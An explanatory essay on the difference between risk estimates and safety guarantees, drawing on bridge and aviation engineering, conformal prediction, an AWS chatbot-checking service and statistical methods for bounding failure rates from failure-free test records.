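# Risk Estimates and Safety Guarantees in Engineering and in AI Safety Claims

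## What a risk estimate says and what a safety guarantee says

A risk estimate is a judgment, usually a number, of how likely a harmful failure is, based on accident records, tests, models or expert opinion. A safety guarantee is a statement that a system will not cause a certain harm, or will cause it with at most a certain probability, if stated conditions hold. A condition is anything that must be true of the system or the world for an estimate or guarantee to apply. Engineers of bridges, aircraft and nuclear plants have long used both. In AI safety, the word "guarantee" gained prominence in 2024, when a group of researchers proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a family of designs that would give AI systems mathematically derived guarantees.

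An engineer's report on a bridge could say both "Bridges of this type fail about once in 5,000 years" and "This design carries load L if the steel meets grade G." Both statements may be true, but engineers support them in different ways. Since nobody has observed a bridge for 5,000 years, the failure rate comes from pooling the records of many bridges. If 1,000 bridges of the type have each stood for about 100 years and 20 have failed, the rate is one failure per 5,000 bridge-years. The load claim does not require a record of collapses. An engineer derives it from the shape of the parts and the strength of grade G steel, usually by following the rules of a structural design code.

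The two sentences also differ in what evidence would count against them. The estimate implies twenty collapses in the next 100,000 bridge-years, so one collapse would not refute it, but sixty in that period would count heavily against it. A single collapse can refute the load claim, provided that the bridge's steel met the grade and the load stayed below L. If the steel was below grade, the claim's condition was not met, and the collapse does not refute it.

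The 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis is an example of a refutation. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the collapse to gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the members of a truss. A design error had left them with too little load capacity. Investigators tested the steel and concrete and found no deficiency, the trade magazine ENR reported, so the fault was in the design calculation. ENR also reported that nobody had found the original calculations for the plates, so nobody could identify the step that went wrong.

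The estimate implies that the next bridge has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing each year, or about 2% over a century, if it resembles the bridges in the record. The load claim covers every bridge built to the design with steel of grade G. It doesn't state how often such bridges collapse, because it doesn't cover how often a mill delivers bad steel, how often trucks exceed L, or whether a ship might hit a pier.

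### Failure per hour, per mile and per demand

A failure probability means little without its unit. For systems that run continuously, engineers count failures per hour. The best-known figure comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of one type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each. A billion such flights last 1.5 billion hours, so the usual requirement is a failure rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

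For cars the natural unit is the mile. Bloomfield and Rushby give the fatal accident rate in the United States as a little over 10 per billion miles, and consider a target for self-driving cars of one death per billion miles. To compare that with the aviation figure one needs a speed. At 25 miles per hour, a billion miles take 40 million hours, so the target equals 2.5×10⁻⁸ per hour, some 25 times looser than the aircraft requirement. (Their report prints 4×10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a slip in the conversion.)

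Other systems, such as the emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant, operate only when needed, and the useful measure for them is the probability of failure on demand. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. If the plant needs it twice a year, an unprotected emergency will occur about once in 500 years. If the plant deteriorates and needs it twenty times a year, the interval falls to about 50 years, even though the shutdown system is no less reliable than before. The number of harmful answers an AI model gives also depends on how often it is used. If it gives one harmful answer per million requests and receives ten million requests a day, it will give about ten harmful answers a day.

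### Chance, ignorance and Knightian uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty behind these numbers comes from chance variation, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. For example, the strongest gust at the bridge next January will differ from last January's. More data can improve the estimate of how gusts vary, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) points out, but the variation remains. Uncertainty can also come from a lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A weld either has a crack or does not, and an inspector with the right instrument can find out.

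In practice, aleatory and epistemic uncertainty occur together. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies by chance, and engineers know its statistics only from limited historical data. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. On that definition, an aleatory uncertainty can become epistemic when someone invents a better instrument.

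*It's all in your head* (2026) goes further and argues that personal probability can express both uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance. It considers a computer program that prints 1 with a known chance *f*. Suppose an observer knows only this and regards repeated runs as exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti then implies that the observer's own probability for a 1 on the next run must equal *f*. For a single run, it makes no difference whether the uncertainty came from chance or from ignorance.

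Whether failures are independent or share a cause makes a large difference across many copies of a design. Suppose each bridge built to a design has an independent 1% chance of failing. Among 100 bridges, at least one collapse is likely (about 63%), and the loss of all of them is practically impossible. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the design has a flaw that brings down every bridge built to it. Then there is a 99% chance of no collapse and a 1% chance of losing all 100. The next bridge has a 1% chance of failing in both cases, so that number alone doesn't distinguish them. The difference matters for any product that comes in many identical copies, including software.

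Sometimes nobody has a sound basis for any probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, now called Knightian uncertainty. An insurer who knows how often houses burn can treat the losses as a regular cost, but nobody has comparable data on how heavy trucks will be in sixty years or what people will try to do with a technology that does not exist yet.

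A numerical risk estimate has to assign probabilities to things such as human behaviour, or leave them out. A guarantee can sometimes avoid this problem by covering every possibility within a range. For example, a guarantee that a bridge will hold any truck up to a given weight doesn't depend on how common such trucks are. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests treating human behaviour this way. The world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, would list a set of ways a person might act. The system would have to meet its safety specification in every one of these cases, where the specification is a precise statement of which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. This removes the need for probabilities within the set, but gives no protection against behaviour the modellers left out.

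### Four uses of "guarantee"

The most demanding kind of safety guarantee is a deductive proof. It shows that a system meets its specification in every case its conditions cover, including untested ones. This is the most valuable form for the person at risk because it doesn't rely on luck, but its value depends on whether the conditions are true in that person's situation. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues make every guarantee relative to a world model.

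People also call a statistical bound a guarantee. A tester might report "fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, at 95% confidence". The 95% means that, over many such tests, the method sets the bound too low at most one time in twenty. The bound limits how often the failure happens, but it doesn't assure any one person that it won't happen to them. It also depends on the tests having resembled real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention. They write that one may conclude its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. That conclusion may no longer hold if other drivers later learn that they can cut in front of such cars.

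In computer science and statistics, a guarantee may be asymptotic, which means that a result becomes correct as data or computation grows without limit. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this form. An estimated upper bound on the probability of harm may qualify if the estimate converges with more computation, as it does in many sampling methods. But people use the system after a finite amount of computation, when the estimate may still have a large error. An asymptotic guarantee helps the person at risk only if someone can also show how large the error may be after a given number of samples.

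In everyday use, a guarantee is a promise with a remedy. A manufacturer that guarantees a boiler for ten years promises to repair or replace it if it breaks in that time. The law can also punish failure. Bloomfield and Rushby open their report with the Code of Hammurabi, nearly 4,000 years old, under which a builder was to be put to death if his bad work made a house fall and kill its owner. Such a penalty gives builders a strong motive for care, but neither it nor a warranty rules out failure or bounds its probability. A contractual promise is therefore not a safety guarantee in the sense defined above. Its value to the person at risk depends on whether they survive the harm and can find someone able to pay.

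### How safe, and how sure

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask for two judgments in a safety assessment: how safe the system is, and how confident we can be in our assessment of it. The first might be that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, sustained for 20 hours. The second might be that we are "95% confident", which they take to mean that we expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Engineers use reliability analysis to judge how safe the system is, but experts have to judge how confident we can be by considering whether that analysis is sound.

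Confidence in this sense is how sure someone can justifiably be that a claim about the failure rate is right. It is broader than the tester's 95%, which accounts only for chance variation in the sample. An expert must also allow for the possibility that assumptions about the environment are wrong, a hazard was overlooked, or the argument contains a mistake.

A failure rate and the confidence in it measure different things, and a tiny failure rate cannot make up for modest confidence. Suppose we are 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the rate would be 10⁻⁴ per hour if we are wrong. The chance of failure in the next hour is then about 5×10⁻⁶, five thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the assessment is wrong.

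Engineering measures can improve safety and confidence by different amounts. Bloomfield and Rushby expect both to improve with a guard, a simple, thoroughly checked component that monitors a complex one while it runs. They expect less from adding a second, independently developed version of the main component. This probably makes the system a good deal safer, but it is hard to establish how much safer, so confidence rises less. They think random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) provide very low confidence in components built by machine learning, whose workings engineers do not yet understand in detail.

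### Where the line runs

Risk estimates, like safety guarantees, can be about the future. For example, the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed on March 26, 2024, after the containership *Dali* struck it. A year later the NTSB announced that the bridge had been almost 30 times above the acceptable risk threshold for critical or essential bridges in the guidance of AASHTO, the association of US state highway officials. Such a figure comes from an estimate of how often per year a ship will bring the bridge down. The inputs listed by the NTSB (2025) are the geometry of the piers and spans, the force they can resist, the waterway and the vessels that use it. They do not include a past collapse of the same bridge.

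A guarantee can also be about a probability. Suppose that a car has two obstacle detectors, that each misses at most one obstacle in 1,000, and that their misses are independent. Then both detectors miss the same obstacle at most once in a million times. This conclusion is a probability, but it follows deductively from the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues set out this reasoning in general form. An estimate, meanwhile, can sound certain and contain no numbers, as when a veteran engineer declares from long experience that a valve "cannot stick".

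A guarantee is derived from stated conditions, so anyone who accepts the conditions and finds no error in the derivation must accept the conclusion. An estimate is inferred from evidence, and it can be wrong even if all the evidence is correct. For example, 20 collapses in 100,000 bridge-years give an estimated rate of one per 5,000 bridge-years, but the same count could easily occur if the true rate were one per 4,000 or one per 6,000. A statistical bound involves both kinds of reasoning. We can prove from sampling theory that the method errs at most one time in twenty, but we have to infer from a particular system's test results that its rate lies below the bound.

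Most serious safety arguments contain both kinds of step, and Bloomfield and Rushby want them kept apart. They generally expect each step of argument to be deductive, so that the smaller claims together entail the larger one. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims, and an assessor weighs how much it adds to prior belief and whether it would support the opposite claim equally well. In the example of the two obstacle detectors, multiplying the miss rates is the deductive part. Tests have to supply the figure of one miss in 1,000 and any reason to believe that fog will not blind both detectors at once.

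## Identifying what a safety claim asserts, and why estimates pass for guarantees

Published safety claims seldom keep proof and evidence apart. A press release may put a target, a test result and a theorem into one sentence, and the reader then has to separate them. It helps to ask six questions, in this order:

1. Which event does the claim concern, and per what unit? "Once in a million" could refer to wrong answers or to injuries, and it could be per request, per hour or per user.
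2. Is the number a target, a measurement or the result of a proof? A target records what someone requires, and it is no evidence that the system meets it.
3. On what evidence does the claim rest? Records of use, laboratory tests, a calculation from the failure rates of parts and an expert's opinion can all yield the same number.
4. Under which conditions does it hold?
5. How confident can anyone be in it, and does that confidence allow for mistakes in the reasoning as well as for chance in the sample?
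6. Who bears the loss if the claim is wrong? An airline may have to honour a refund that its chatbot wrongly promised, while the chatbot's vendor loses nothing. If the claimant has little to lose, someone else should check the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby ask similar questions about the safety frameworks of AI companies, including what the system is, how good it has to be and how much to trust it. They begin with the system because hazards lie in its surroundings. For the same reason, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

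### Five common misreadings

The civil aviation requirement of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is a target, though people often take it for a measurement. It appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aircraft. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning it should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA calls such values "guidelines for acceptable risk" and adds that they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Nobody found the figure by counting failures, which would take billions of flight hours.

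British regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour in the 1960s, while working on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Analysing every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The requirement therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft.

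A manufacturer's calculation that a design meets the target is still an estimate. The FAA acknowledges that component failure data are typically too imprecise to give accurate probabilities, and it may accept a result up to three times the target. The agency also considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is therefore not an observed failure rate or the chance of a crash.

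People also mistake 95% confidence for 95% safety. Suppose one tester reports with 99% confidence that a system fails on at most one in 10 requests, and another reports with 90% confidence that a second system fails on at most one in 10,000. A reader who makes this mistake will prefer the first system, though the evidence for the second is far better.

People can also leave out a claim's conditions when they repeat it. For example, the phrase "extremely improbable" omits the conditions in the FAA's guidance, which requires the manufacturer to give convincing evidence that the failure should not be expected in service if the aircraft matches the approved design and its crew and mechanics follow approved procedures. An airline that skips inspections can't rely on the claim, even if the original analysis was perfect.

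A very small number is also easy to read as "never". Suppose an aircraft type has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over 100 million flights of 90 minutes, the fleet would suffer about 15 catastrophic failures. The limit would permit this, though a real design may do much better.

The FAA does not let designers use probabilities to argue that a failure will never happen. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and must show that the aircraft would survive. They may leave out a failure only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen. A claim that a failure will never happen is even harder to support for machine learning. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*,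 Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note that engineers sometimes treat conventional safety software as possibly perfect, but they consider perfection unlikely for neural networks because failures in them are too easy to find.

The fifth misreading is to treat a certificate that developers followed a process as a guarantee of how the system will perform. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which it defines as "planned and systematic actions" to show that the developers have found and corrected errors. A certificate earned this way records that the developers took these actions, but it does not include a failure rate.

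The Boeing 737 MAX had FAA certification when two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the crashes to the requirements, because nobody had addressed the likelihood and hazards of a single sensor failing. They also report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks a system against its safety requirements. Aviation's processes thus have a better record of verifying that aircraft meet their safety requirements than of getting those requirements right.

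### Conformal prediction and the case at hand

A guarantee can be mathematically correct and still not apply to the case a person cares about. Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for learned components, and aim instead for "provable statistical guarantees". One widely used method of this kind is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Glenn Shafer and others developed from the late 1990s.

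Suppose a hospital has a model that assigns probabilities to possible diagnoses from a photograph of the skin. The hospital wants a list of diagnoses that includes the true one 90% of the time. It takes 99 past cases with known diagnoses that were not used to train the model. For each case, it computes an error score, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold. For a new patient, it computes the score each diagnosis would have if it were the true one, and lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

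The true diagnosis is on the list exactly when its score is at or below the threshold. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 earlier ones, so that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. Leaving ties aside, the chance that it ranks 90th or lower is 90 in 100. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The method then guarantees

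P(the list contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

This is the "coverage guarantee", and it holds even for a poor model. A poor model produces long lists, and a list of every possible diagnosis always contains the true one.

The 90% is an average over patients. If 90% of patients have common conditions, which the lists include 97% of the time, and 10% have rare conditions, which the lists include only 27% of the time, the overall figure is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%. The guarantee holds, but the list for a patient with a rare condition probably omits that condition.

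Separate calibration for common and rare conditions can fix this if the hospital has enough cases of each. No method can do the same for every individual without further assumptions. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021) that such a guarantee would generally make the predictions too broad to be useful.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past cases. A hospital that calibrates once, on 99 patients, fixes one threshold and may use it for years. The long-run coverage of such thresholds varies with the set of patients used, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so this hospital's coverage may be 86% or 93%. These figures also assume that future patients resemble past ones, and a new camera could make that assumption false.

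### A product with a proof and a percentage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules, for example on refunds or mortgages. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate and wrote that its tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), AWS put an estimate and a guarantee in one sentence, writing that the feature delivers "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses and offers "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

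A proof that an answer is correct would leave no room for a 1% error. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the service's developers An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works. Language models first translate the company's policy into logical rules, which its staff can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then determines whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises. Errors remain possible because only the solver's step is a proof, and the translations it relies on can be wrong.

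The proof step can catch errors that model reviewers miss. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. Admission with the ordinary senior discount costs $35.75 after tax, but the rules also let visitors buy $15 of park credit for $9. Using credit reduces the discount, yet the total comes to about $35.34, so the visitor can get in. The solver found this case, while two Claude models that the developers asked to check the chatbot's answer both accepted it.

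The percentage comes from tests of the whole service. An and colleagues report a "soundness" above 99%, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. This is probably the 99% in the announcements, although AWS does not define "accuracy" there. Rejections count as decisions, so a checker that rejected every answer would score 100%. The table compares the service at its default setting with a single language model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, on one benchmark of 1,689 answers.

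| | Automated Reasoning checks | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | 179 | 671 |
| Wrong approvals | 10 | 49 |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Share of correct answers approved | 14.9% | 55.0% |
| Soundness | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Accuracy (all decisions that were right) | 42.4% | 67.0% |

A user who sees an approval wants to know how often approvals are wrong. On this benchmark, about one in 18 was wrong, rather than the one in 100 that the 99% figure might suggest. The service made far fewer wrong approvals than the language model, but mainly because it approved far fewer answers. That may be a sensible tradeoff for a bank that would rather send a customer to a human than give a wrong answer, but the 99% figure doesn't show it. One benchmark also can't show how the service performs on a particular company's policy after the company's experts have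 corrected the rules.

The service also reports a "confidence" score for each translation. An and colleagues compute it by having several language models translate the same text and measuring how many of the translations agree. With three models, a score of 1.0 means that all three agreed, but all three can misread a sentence in the same way. The ten wrong approvals in the table occurred at the setting that requires full agreement.

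AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, states the main condition, which is that a "valid" result covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables capture. The guide gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service might approve the claim.

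A more accurate description of the product would therefore be that an approved answer follows from the rules if the translations are right and the policy's variables capture everything relevant. It would also include the result of one test of the whole service, in which 10 of 179 approvals were wrong.

### Why the confusion persists

In *From the Casino to the Jungle* (2009), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson identified one reason estimates pass for guarantees. He called it the "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating a jungle as if it were a casino. A roulette player knows every possible outcome and can work out its odds from the wheel, so two players will get the same answer. An explorer in a jungle doesn't know the probability of each danger, or even what all the dangers are. Estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle differed about a thousandfold within NASA, but an estimate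 written as "1 in 100,000" looks just like roulette odds.

Hansson objected to probabilistic analysis only when engineers used it alone, because it tends to limit their attention to dangers that someone can put a number on. Older practices can protect against other dangers too. A beam three times as strong as the expected load requires has a margin for bad steel, bad arithmetic and loads nobody thought of, and the engineer doesn't need to estimate the probability of any of them.

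In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that tests and models cannot establish the extreme reliability that society demands of airliners and nuclear reactors. Every test differs from real use, and experts have to judge which differences matter. Regulators therefore depend on expert judgment, including judgments about which engineers to trust. In public, however, he says, they present the result as the product of rules and calculation, because a number seems more objective than an opinion.

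Downer accepts that modern airliners are extremely safe. He credits this largely to long service, cautious changes to proven designs and thorough investigation of accidents. If he is right, engineers can't use similar calculations to show that a reactor, or any other technology without such a history, is as reliable as an airliner.

The 10⁻⁹ figure began with a rough percentage and an assumed count of 100, which supports part of Downer's argument. But the FAA acknowledges the role of judgment in its technical guidance, writing that engineering and operational judgment "form the basis of any showing of compliance" and that a quantitative analysis alone is generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable. The false impression of precision must arise later, when people repeat the number without the guidance.

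Defenders of numerical targets reply that a target can improve a design even if nobody can measure whether the design meets it. Suppose a flight-control channel fails once in 100,000 hours. A single channel then misses the 10⁻⁹ target by a factor of 10,000. With two independent channels, the chance that both fail in the same one-hour flight is 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared power supply, that chance rises to about 10⁻⁸ and the design misses the target again. The calculation gives the designer a reason to separate the power supplies, and that reason holds even if the failure rates are off by a factor of three.

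Numerical limits can also set maintenance schedules. For a hidden failure that could contribute to a catastrophe, the FAA accepts a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time the fault could go unnoticed. A part that fails on average once in 100,000 hours needs a check at least every 100 hours.

The FAA has kept the Concorde values because experience in service shows that the safety achieved remains acceptable. That experience is good evidence for the FAA's whole approach, which combines the numbers with backup systems, the rule on single failures and expert review, but it can't show how much the numbers contributed. The FAA also restricts the numbers to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". A worn valve has a failure rate that an engineer can enter into the calculation, but a mistake in the requirements, like the one behind the 737 MAX crashes, has no such rate.

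## Calculating what a failure-free record supports

The most direct evidence about a failure rate is a record of use with the failures counted. For a fairly safe system, the count is often zero. Dividing zero by the number of trials gives a failure rate of zero, which nobody should believe, but a short calculation from the same record gives an upper bound on the failure probability.

### The zero-failure bound

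Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the upper bound at 95% confidence, we look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

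*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so 100 such trials give a bound of about 3%. Other confidence levels change only the numerator.

| Confidence | Upper bound after *n* clean trials | Clean trials needed to claim "below one in a million" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69/*n* | 0.69 million |
| 63% | 1.0/*n* | 1.0 million |
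| 90% | 2.3/*n* | 2.3 million |
| 95% | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million |
| 99% | 4.6/*n* | 4.6 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while lowering the upper bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

As with any statistical bound, the 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular system is below the bound. That probability also depends on what there was reason to believe before the test.

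### A million miles without intervention

In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a failure "probably" fails less than once per million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The record therefore supports a failure rate below one per million miles with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, it supports a rate below about one per 333,000 miles. Claiming a rate below one per million miles at 95% confidence would require about three million failure-free miles.

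Few people would accept 63% confidence for a safety claim, though "probably" may be a fair word for it. A car that fails twice as often as claimed, once in 500,000 miles, would have a 14% chance of driving the million miles without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tester chose which miles to count before driving them. A car that fails on average once every 333,000 miles has a 5% chance of completing any given million miles without a failure. If a company makes 14 such runs and reports only the best one, it has about an even chance of reporting a million failure-free miles. A reader should therefore ask for the whole record, including the runs with failures.

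An intervention is also a different event from a crash. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn against assuming that a car is safer because interventions have fallen. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more and watch the road less, so they may fail to step in when they should. A company judged on interventions also has a reason to reduce them, even if the car doesn't become safer.

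### Three billion hours

The rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours to support the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly that many hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about 340 years. Two papers made this argument about software in 1993, when airliners were switching to computerized controls.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test that ends at the first failure and wrongly rejects only 5% of good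 systems would also accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. To accept the worse system only about 1% of the time, the tester would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

They also examined ways around the problem. One is to find and fix faults, then project the improvement forward. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one bug was removed to 0.08% after six were removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 removals, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years before the last of those bugs caused a failure.

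Another way to shorten the wait is to test faster than real time. If a system makes only one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, this could cut the wait to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way would save little time.

The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), showed how quickly debugging reaches diminishing returns. In its data from a command and control system, twelve times as much testing raised the estimated average time to the next failure less than fourfold. This is probably because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that cause rare ones. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

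They argued that nobody could know software was so reliable until it had seen a great deal of use, not that software could never be so reliable. They also found little help in the developer's history. If a development method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short.

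Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stood by their basic message, but clarified that they had not set a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software. Others had cited them for such a limit, for example one failure in 10,000 demands. They had set none because the amount of feasible testing differs between systems and grows as computers get cheaper. With very large simulated tests, however, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is right and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure.

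### An even chance of as long again

A person about to rely on a system may care less about its failure rate than about whether it will work without failing during the next period of use. Calculating the probability of that requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution expressing belief before the test) and updates it with the test results.

Suppose the prior is uniform, so that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability of *n* clean trials is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all values of *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *n* + *m* clean trials is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by the same calculation. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *m* more clean trials after *n* have gone well:

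P(*m* more clean trials) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

With *m* = 1, this is the formula for the next product of a development method. With *m* = *n*, it is just over one half, so a long failure-free record gives only about an even chance of another one as long. Littlewood and Strigini get the same answer for hours of operation. They conclude that someone with no prior evidence must see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

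The self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a failure has an even chance of driving another million without one, and about a 9% chance of driving ten million more. If the company sells 1,000 such cars and each drives a million miles, the fleet will cover 1,000 times the test distance, and the chance that none of the cars fails is about one in 1,000.

The uniform prior also reproduces the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, it gives a 95% probability that *p* is below about 3/*n*. But it is an odd choice for a car, because before any testing it gives a probability of one half that the car fails on more than half of all miles, and only one in a million that it fails on less than one mile in a million. Engineers who have designed, simulated and checked a car know more than that, but it is difficult to include their knowledge in the prior without also including their optimism.

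### Conservative Bayesian inference

One way to do this is conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers in London developed for systems such as nuclear shutdown software. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates. Few assessors can defend that much detail, and with few or no failures in the data the invented detail can decide the result. In the conservative method, the assessor proceeds as follows:

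1. State only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value."
2. Consider every prior that agrees with those beliefs. There are infinitely many.
3. Find the one that, after the test results, gives the least confidence in the claim.
4. Report that confidence. Anyone who accepts the stated beliefs and the model of the test must then be at least that confident.

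In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this to the claim that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. They compare this with *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the zero-failure bound. Dividing 3 by the human rate shows that a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim at 95% confidence.

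Suppose the developer aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that the car meets this goal. The assessor's only other assumption is that no car can average fewer than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

The worst prior puts all 90% exactly at the goal, because a car that only just meets the goal is less likely to produce a clean record than any safer car. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a clean record is as likely as it can be if the claim is false. The odds in favour of the claim are 9 to 1 before the test and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence.

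A fleet of cars at the goal would drive 69 million miles without a death 99% of the time, and a fleet just worse than human drivers would do so 47% of the time. After such a record, the odds become 9 × 0.99/0.47, or about 19 to 1. The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the car meets the goal, the same calculation requires 476 million failure-free miles, because the worst prior puts the other 90% of the probability on failure rates just above the claimed one. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the car's failure rate is below the goal, since the assessor stated no belief about lower rates apart from the floor.

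The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million only because the assessor starts with 90% confidence in a rate of about one death in 9 billion miles. That confidence has to come from evidence other than the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They would also want to know how often similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved sound. The method shows that the result depends on this evidence but can't provide it, and if the evidence is weak, 69 million miles are too few.

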